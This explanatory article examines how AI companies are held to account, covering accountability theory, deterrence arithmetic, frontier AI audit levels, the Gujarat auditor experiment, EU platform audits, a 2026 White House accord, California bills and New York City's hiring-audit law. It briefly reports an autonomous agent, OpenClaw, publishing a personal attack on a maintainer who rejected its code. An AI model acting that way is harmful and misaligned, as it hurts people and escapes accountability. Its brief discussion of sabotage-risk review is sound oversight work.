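# Holding AI companies to account: audits, public reporting, antitrust and democratic oversight, and where they fail

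## What it means to hold an AI company to account

Corporate AI accountability is the set of arrangements through which outsiders can make an AI company answer for what it does. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, train the most capable AI systems. Their managers decide what a model learns from, which dangers to test for, when and on what terms to release it, and whose account to close. Most of the people affected by those decisions had no part in them, and some have never used the product. Job applicants, for example, don't choose the software that ranks their applications.

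Societies have long had ways to hold private companies to account when their decisions affect many people. Auditors examine their books, regulators inspect their plants, courts award damages against them, and competition authorities restrain the dominant ones. Versions of all these now exist for AI, and most are new. Judging whether they work requires a clear idea of what they should achieve. That is hard to settle because nearly everyone in the debate favours accountability, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

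### An actor and a forum

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes how William I made English landholders count what they owned in 1085. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now call their rulers to account.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a definition of accountability narrow enough to settle whether a given European Union body was accountable. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, a particular person or body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. An arrangement that is missing even one of these elements may be useful, but Bovens would not call it accountability.

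Scholars disagree about the last element, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions at least be possible, because that possibility separates answering to someone from volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress. The consequences may also come from a third party, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. An outside auditor of an AI company is in much the same position, since its findings have consequences only if a regulator, a customer or an investor acts on them.

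Transparency alone does not hold an AI company to account. A long safety report gives people information with which to judge the developer, but the developer has not been held to account if no particular person or body can question the report and a bad answer has no consequences.

Responsibility is also different from being held to account. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, which comes close to a sense of responsibility, from accountability as a mechanism. How conscientious a company's people are does not settle whether the company has to answer to anyone, such as a court. Outsiders can establish whether the mechanism exists, but they mostly have to take the virtue on trust, and they will not agree on its standards.

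Control is the broadest of these ideas. It includes orders, subsidies and laws that steer conduct in advance. An export ban controls a chipmaker without requiring it to explain anything. Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, but much of its value is that an actor expecting hard questions will often behave differently beforehand.

Bovens wrote about public bodies, and not all of his reasoning applies to companies. On the democratic view, officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, because each received its power from the next. This reasoning does not extend to AI companies, because voters delegated no power to them. His constitutional argument, that forums exist to prevent the concentration and abuse of power, applies better. He also describes the problem of "many hands", in which outsiders cannot work out who inside a large organisation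 did what. One answer is to treat the organisation itself as the actor, which is easy with a company because the law already treats it as a single person that claimants can sue and courts can fine.

### Two meanings of "human oversight"

In AI law, "human oversight" usually means a person watching a machine. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025),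 in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort the arrangements by how closely the person is involved: confirming or correcting outputs as they come, monitoring and stepping in when something goes wrong, or holding final authority over the system.

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to check government algorithms. It concluded that people cannot do the job the policies give them and, worse, that the policies help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm the algorithms cause. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human check works. It would then need democratic review and approval before adopting the algorithm.

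The second meaning of oversight, supervision by people and bodies outside the company's management, is the one that matters for companies. A radiologist can overrule an AI system's reading of one scan, but cannot make the developer hand over the tests the system failed. Green's two stages concern an agency adopting a tool on the public's behalf, so they would need changes to apply to a company selling to the public. The two meanings can also overlap. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight spread over several people and organisations, with an operator checking outputs, an expert reviewing borderline cases and a compliance officer monitoring communication between operators and developers. But they all oversee the system, and leave it to others to judge whether the company should have released it.

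### Concentrated power

Accountability matters more the harder a company is to avoid. Concentrated power here means that one or a few companies can make decisions that bind many people who can neither influence nor avoid them.

Some definitions are wider. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, groups the concentration of power with the concentration of wealth and the resulting inequality. One comment in the study offers a "fairly conclusive" figure: the ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This figure is good evidence of what investors expect those companies to earn but weak evidence of power, because a very valuable company can still lose every customer who dislikes its terms.

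One form of power over others is market power, a company's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. Whether any AI company has market power is contested in antitrust law.

It can also come from dependence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a customer that has fitted its data, workflows, security processes and staff training to one supplier and can no longer leave easily. A government department can get into the same position, and would then be regulating a company it cannot do without. Marciniak calls the result "private governance". The supplier's terms of service determine what research is allowed, how long data is kept and who loses access, much as a public rule would, but nobody voted on them. Marciniak argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest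 when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists. The article is a narrative review, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how common it is.

The remaining form is influence over the rules. Companies lobby, and they warn that compliance costs will drive development to laxer jurisdictions. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes this warning in current debates. Such influence deserves particular suspicion because a company that shapes the rules can weaken every other check on it.

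Suppose a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, any of whom could move to a rival in a minute and take their history along. Its maker has little power over those users on price and quality. Marciniak does not treat size as wrongful in itself, and this provider is easy to replace. But the rivals may run on the same company's cloud, in which case leaving changes less than it seems to. All of them may also have made the same choice, such as whose writing to train on. And people who never joined cannot leave, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to the chatbot. It therefore makes sense to assess a company's power separately for each decision. This company has little power over its subscribers' bills and perhaps a good deal over people who never signed up.

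### Five conditions

A check on an AI company can exist on paper and have no effect. The five conditions below are this reference's own test of whether a check has any effect.

| Condition | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The check reaches the company and the decision that matters | The riskiest model falls outside the legal definition, so nobody asks about it |
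| Information | The forum can get facts the company would rather keep | The forum reads the company's own summary and has nothing to set against it |
| Independent judgement | The people who judge do not need the company's money, jobs or goodwill | The examiner softens a finding to win next year's contract |
| Sanction | A bad judgement costs the company enough to change its conduct | The company pays and carries on |
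| Capacity | The forum has the staff, skills, money and time to use its powers | A strong statute belongs to an office too small to open cases |

The information and sanction conditions come more or less directly from Bovens. Independence is an addition, because Bovens counts an official's own superior as a forum, which would be too lenient for a company. The test also doesn't consider the burden a check imposes, so a check could meet all five conditions and still not be worth having. Bovens warns of accountability excesses, where too many checks turn an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy.

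### When a penalty deters

Sanction and capacity depend on each other, and some old arithmetic shows how. Jeremy Bentham had the idea in 1789. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, built the modern version on the assumption that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For a company weighing up a rule, a penalty deters only if

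*p* × *F* > *G*

where *F* is the size of the penalty, *p* is the chance that someone imposes it, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer saves $20 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and the regulator catches and fines one violation in ten. If the fine is $100 million, its expected cost is $10 million, so the developer still profits by skipping the test. To make skipping the test cost more than it saves, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $200 million or catch more than one violation in five.

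Fines must be larger when regulators make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, show that both clearing the guilty and punishing the innocent weaken deterrence. Punishing the innocent does so because it reduces the difference in expected fines between obeying and breaking the law. The left side of the formula shrinks proportionally by the sum of the two error rates. If the regulator clears a fifth of the guilty companies it investigates and fines one in twenty of the innocent ones, the fine in the example has to exceed about $267 million.

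The expected cost of breaking the law depends on the assumed penalty and the chance of incurring it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a 1% chance of a €1 million fine, an expected cost of €10,000, which is trivial for a firm with billions in profit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that complying with Indian data-protection law is cheaper than defying it. It assumes a maximum penalty of 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion), another 100 crore in lost reputation and a 15% chance of incurring both, so defying the law costs 52.5 crore on average, against 10 crore for complying. Complying would still be cheaper if the chance were only 3%. On these figures, the weak point is the enforcement board's ability to detect breaches, and companies will break even a well-drafted law if the board is underfunded.

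That may be right for data protection. But the 10 crore figure is illustrative, and at 60 crore the same company would break the law. For a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability, complying could delay a release, and the gain from not waiting could far exceed any compliance budget.

When the potential harm is very large, a fine imposed only after the harm occurs may be too small to deter it, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the law can instead penalise the dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, and that this deters equally well with a smaller sanction. The equivalent in AI would be to fine a company for skipping a test, even if no accident has occurred.

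Fear is not the only reason companies obey rules. Some break rules because they do not know them, and for those companies *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* suggests providing information before making threats. The formula applies to companies that have calculated whether breaking a rule is worthwhile.

### When nobody can answer

All of this assumes there is somebody to question. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) asked when that assumption fails so completely that no effort can produce accountability. They analysed 15 papers and re-read 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical, seven were legal and seven worked on AI's social side. They identified 20 conditions in nine categories and applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

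Some of the conditions that weaken accountability concern people. Responsibility may be spread across so many teams and suppliers that no one holds it. People may shift the blame or put profit ahead of accountability, and those in charge may describe AI as too complex to govern. The rules may be unclear, or the engineers may never have heard of them. Other conditions concern the technology. Blaming the software leaves no one to punish because, as one interviewee put it, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." A system may also act too fast for anyone to supervise, or in ways that nobody can trace or explain.

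OpenClaw showed signs of 17 of the 20. After a volunteer maintainer of a programming library rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week, no one could identify the person running the agent.

The title overstates the study's findings. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no effort can succeed while the arrangement of actors, systems and institutions stays as it is, which is close to true by definition. They also say that new rules or a different liability regime would change most of the conditions. The evidence is limited too, because the interviews were collected for another project. OpenClaw is, in their words, the most autonomous publicly documented system of its kind, so a high score for it is weak evidence about ordinary products.

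The prospects for holding companies to account are better than the title suggests. The conditions that no reform can remove concern software, which cannot understand or suffer a penalty, whereas a company can pay one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that the systems are persons, and the idea may help to trace where power lies, but it calls for caution because accountability needs an actor that can answer for what it does.

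What does carry over to companies is a point that Nguyen and colleagues make about forums. Obstacles disable them selectively: commercial secrecy defeats public scrutiny but leaves a body with powers to compel disclosure able to act, while a disclaimer of liability blocks a court and does nothing to stop a journalist. It therefore matters which forum is asking. For AI companies the main candidates are:

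- independent auditors
- the public, through the reports that developers publish
- those who receive incident reports and whistleblowers' disclosures
- regulators with power to inspect, fine and withdraw models
- antitrust authorities, including those that review mergers
- legislatures, and the voters who elect them
- state attorneys general and the courts
- the company's own board and owners

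## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

AI companies hold most of the facts that anyone would need to judge them, and an independent audit is one way to obtain those facts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out in detail how outsiders could examine frontier developers. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would get more work if companies adopted the plan. They are also among the few people who have tried anything like it.

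### What counts as an audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification, evaluation and auditing, though people use the word "audit" loosely for all three. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or describing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it, for example by testing how often a chatbot gives false medical advice. An audit can include both, but it is more systematic. A qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims so that other people can rely on what the company says, or know that it meets a standard.

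Many companies have internal auditors who work apart from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not think employees are independent enough to reassure outsiders. A third-party audit requires an outside body with access to non-public information. A university laboratory that tests a chatbot through an ordinary subscription is therefore not auditing it, even though the laboratory is independent. On this strict definition, they thought that auditing of frontier AI did not yet exist as a field at the end of 2025. They do count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at the lowest level of audit they define.

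### The argument for audits

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, and it has commercial reasons to find them safe. Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outside auditor could learn the same facts without that commercial pressure. If the auditor reports honestly and somebody acts on an unfavorable report, the company can no longer release a dangerous model just by declaring it safe.

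This argument needs four premises:

1. The auditor sees enough of the company to know whether its claims are true.
2. There is a standard against which to judge what the auditor sees.
3. The auditor can report a bad result without suffering for it.
4. A bad result costs the company something.

All four conditions must hold at once. One is the need for a standard, and the other three are the conditions of information, independent judgement and sanction, applied to an auditor.

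### How much the auditor sees

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much to trust an audit's conclusion. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access to the systems | Access to the organisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | A few internal documents, some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
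| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs | Safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internals of every model, training data, continuous monitoring | Any process or decision, all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, checks on the chips themselves | Full access for several separate teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

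At AAL-1, auditors mostly test the model from outside. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and they can spot glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They will miss abilities that take unusual skill to draw out. They cannot tell whether staff follow the documents, and they would not notice anything the company set out to hide. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they recommend it as the minimum for every frontier developer.

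AAL-2 auditors re-run a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, rather than relying mainly on what the company tells them. This can expose carelessness, rules that staff ignore, and good results that the company picked from a larger, worse set. But the auditors only know about the areas they sampled, and they still assume that the company is not deceiving them. They would miss a secret training run or something the company had concealed for years. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.

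The lead auditor at AAL-3 stays for years and may look at anything. Detailed records of how the company uses its chips would let the auditors notice a large undisclosed training run, and they could catch most other concealment and corner-cutting. A company could still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or colluding with others, and they could not rule out that someone had compromised the chips before delivery. AAL-3 is also the first level at which the plan requires someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

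AAL-4 auditors assume that the company is cheating and has plenty of resources to do so. They arrive unannounced and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They should be able to detect even a fairly small hidden training run, but a method of evasion that nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat them. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

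Auditors at the lower levels can draw the wrong conclusion about a company even when they are right about everything they examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The public chatbot may behave well while a business partner or the company's own researchers use a version with fewer restrictions. Engineers may loosen a filter or connect a new tool the week after the audit ends. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out as part of a larger system that chains many steps together. Or the product may be secure while the stored model is not, and a thief who copies the model can run it without any safeguards. At least two frontier companies have already had research stolen.

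They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company. That seems right, but current practice falls far short of it. By their account, at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer and tested a model at a single point in time. The few with privileged access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer had considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluators could publish.

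### A standard to judge by

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. Frontier AI has no comparable rules that everyone accepts or that are detailed enough to apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assess a company against a mix of regulations, industry practice and the company's own published safety policies.

In one comparison of AI companies' own policies with the California and New York laws on frontier AI, both the policies and the laws dealt only partly with deliberate misuse and with models that behave in ways nobody intended. The two state laws also leave out harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, covers more. The companies' policies are also a weak standard for audits, because a developer that promises very little can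 easily keep its promises.

Auditors also need to know when an old finding has expired. Accountants have thresholds for what is "material", or large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed how much a model must change before it needs a new audit. It is easier to agree on how auditors should behave than on how safe a model must be, and some rules for auditors already exist. Under the AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and should choose their own methods.

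### The auditors of Gujarat

Audits don't help if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. The clearest test of this problem comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on factory auditors, run with the state's pollution regulator.

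Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who cheated. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

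In practice, plants shopped around for a favorable report. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants that stayed in the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

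The experiment covered 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges sent staff back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
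- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved the most, which Duflo and colleagues link to the fact that the regulator usually saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

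Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and the same firms did more honest work under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Higher profits do not explain it well either, because honest measurement added about 26,000 rupees in costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average.

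The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. And if plants can still choose their auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their readings are checked. A government that copied only one of the changes should not expect anything like an 80% improvement.

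The evidence from Gujarat may not carry over to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments, but an AI model may have changed by then. Two competent teams can also disagree about how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it. Gujarat also had legal limits for each pollutant and a regulator that punished plants.

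But AI auditors depend on the companies for access as well as money. A company can refuse to renew that access, so even an evaluator funded by charitable donations has a reason to avoid offending the company. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, quotes evaluators as telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she wants tougher rules, but it is what we would expect from the Gujarat results.

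The results also weaken the case for part of the plan for assurance levels. AAL-1 and AAL-2 let the audited company pay, and they rely on safeguards such as disclosure of conflicts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a mix of clients. Auditors in Gujarat falsified reports despite safeguards of that general kind. The plan therefore allows the riskiest way of paying auditors at the levels where auditors also accept the most without checking. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger, and cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds got past their auditors, as examples of what can happen when a few large clients provide most of an auditor's income. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that an auditor of frontier AI could stay below that, because there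 are so few developers. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

### Europe's platform audits

The European Union already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for their own audits. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large. Each must be audited at least once a year by an auditor it chooses.

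The article includes safeguards meant to limit a platform's influence over the auditor it pays. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the year before or the year after the audit. No auditor may serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

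The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the platform has met its duties under the Act. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit report and its reply, though it can remove confidential passages. This partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because the company has to explain itself in response to someone else's judgement.

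A negative audit opinion does not carry a fine. Only the Commission can impose one, up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for its paid blue checkmarks, its poor archive of advertisements and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened that case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, before platforms published their first audits late that year, so the fine is not evidence that a bad audit leads to punishment.

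The European system resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Platforms pick their auditors, no central fund pays them, and the limit on repeat business is ten years, compared with three in Gujarat. Publishing the reports is an improvement, since Gujarat's went only to the plant and the regulator, and large audit firms have reputations to protect. Without something like Gujarat's repeat readings, it is hard to know whether that is enough to keep auditors honest. Article 37 covers an AI model only if it is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated.

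### The White House accord

The United States has no such law for AI developers, only an accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

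The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that they set dates in January for control standards and for reviews by their boards.

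This puts the auditors a month ahead of the standards, so an auditor hired in December will begin work before the companies have settled the minimum controls that an auditor would naturally check. A hiring deadline also doesn't settle the harder questions of what the auditor may see, whether the audit covers models that only the company's own staff use, and whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A company could meet the deadlines with a three-week AAL-1 audit of one model and keep the report to itself.

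The companies also choose the auditors they hire, and Faisal notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. In the deterrence formula, the fine *F* is therefore zero, so raising the chance of detection can't make a breach unprofitable. The companies still risk embarrassment, and perhaps the White House turning the accord into law if they ignore it. The prospect of a law may well be enough to make them let auditors in, but it's less likely to make a company publish a finding that would delay its next model. The accord shares the main weakness of Gujarat's old system and lacks the legal duty that at least made plants file a report.

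### California and the ASSURE Act

California has started with the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, Lost Coast Outpost reports. SB 813 provides for standards governing "independent verification organizations", the bodies that would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of evaluators. The governor's office calls the standards the first of their kind in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The registry does not have to be fully operational until 1 January 2029, as de Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Neither law has yet led to an audit of an AI model.

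AB 1, a bill that California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would go much further. It would rewrite SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers. According to her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), all frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before releasing them or using them internally. Those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development would also have to accept "embedded evaluators", whom the state would assign to examine the company from inside. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

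AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on the first day of the legislature's session, must still pass both houses and get the governor's signature before it takes effect. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the text (Mowshowitz, 2026), the state's attorney general is a formal co-sponsor, the speaker of the assembly is a co-author, and some OpenAI staff support the bill. Mowshowitz also strongly endorses it, expecting the legislature to fix its technical faults.

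It is important that the state assigns the evaluators, because they then don't need to please the company to be hired again. The duty to assess models before internal use also matters, because it covers systems that an audit of public products would miss.

Assignment was only one of the four changes in Gujarat, so it would be a mistake to rely on it alone. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became more truthful once their incentives changed. If California wants a similar result, it should make sure the company does not control the evaluators' pay, and it should send a second team to repeat some of their tests.

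Congress could also stop the bill from taking full effect. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's session opened.

### Objections

Audits take money and people's time. The sums look small for the companies in question. A developer at AB 1's threshold of $100 million a year would spend at most 0.6% of that on one AAL-1 audit, though several million dollars a year for AAL-3 would hurt a company of that size. A stronger objection is that if audits are voluntary, careful developers pay for them and careless ones save the money, while a serious accident at any company damages the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues make this point and want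 wide participation for that reason, but it is an argument for making audits compulsory.

**Secrecy.** Frontier models are valuable to thieves, and each outsider given access to one is another person who might leak it. An auditor with several clients could also carry ideas between them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and prospective buyers. They suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors see different parts. Software can also help in principle. OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that protects both the developer's and the tester's secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Their argument is convincing for AAL-1, where auditors see little that a thief could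 use, but less so for AAL-3, where auditors would have access to everything.

Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, and many of the people who understand the models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other experts with shares help on narrow tasks if they disclose their holdings. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. Frontier AI has far fewer, so choosing an auditor at random would offer less protection. Under the accord, six companies are also looking for auditors in the same month.

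Governments could audit AI companies themselves, and some already test models before release. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They think most governments cannot hire enough experts or move fast enough, and they don't want all the power over AI oversight in one place. But they want the government to license the auditors and punish negligent ones, on the model of the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The experience of Gujarat suggests that auditors need such a body to check their work.

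**False reassurance.** The public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. An AI developer could likewise advertise that its model passed an audit when the auditors spent only three weeks on one version of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level and what the auditors left out, and that its conclusions expire when the model changes. This would help people who read the reports carefully, but most customers will only see the advertisement.

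Gujarat's regulator assumed that the audit reports were unreliable and gave most of them only a token review. The plants went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody acted on them.

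## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an outside audit before they can use some kinds of software to choose between job applicants. No government had required bias audits of commercial AI systems before, so the city has the longest record of what such a requirement achieves. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers résumé screeners and candidate scorers rather than frontier models, and it binds the employers that use the software, not the companies that build it. Unlike the White House accord, however, it imposes a legal duty and a fine.

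### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules for it, which it finished in April 2023 after two earlier drafts. An employer has to work through these steps:

1. It checks whether its software is an "automated employment decision tool". The software must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. A computer must also have worked out, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. Spreadsheets and junk-mail filters don't count, and neither does software that only transcribes interviews.
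2. It checks how it uses the output. The law applies only if the output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion.
3. An independent auditor tests the tool for differences between the sexes, between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations such as Asian women and white men. The employer must stop using the tool once the latest audit is more than a year old.
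4. The employer posts a summary of the results on the jobs pages of its website, along with the date it began using the tool.
5. At least ten business days before using the tool, it notifies applicants who live in the city and tells them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't oblige the employer to offer one.

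The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. But the employer still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

### When a person makes the decision

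The law's reach depends mostly on the phrase "substantially assist or replace". Under the department's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other grounds.

Two banks might license the same résumé scorer but use it differently. One interviews everybody who scores above 80, so it needs an audit. The other weights the score at 40%, a recruiter's reading of the application at 40% and years of experience at 20%. The score does not outweigh the recruiter's reading, so this bank needs no audit, publishes nothing and tells applicants nothing. Its recruiters may see the score while they read and rarely disagree with it.

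An employer can need an audit even if a person signs the final offer. In one example from the rules, an employer that uses a tool only to screen résumés and schedule interviews needs an audit. To fall outside the law, an employer has to say that something else, such as a recruiter's judgement, counts for at least as much as the score at the stage where it uses the tool. The employer doesn't have to file this statement about its internal habits anywhere, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Green found something similar in policies on government algorithms, where a human check of doubtful value helps an institution avoid accountability for its software.

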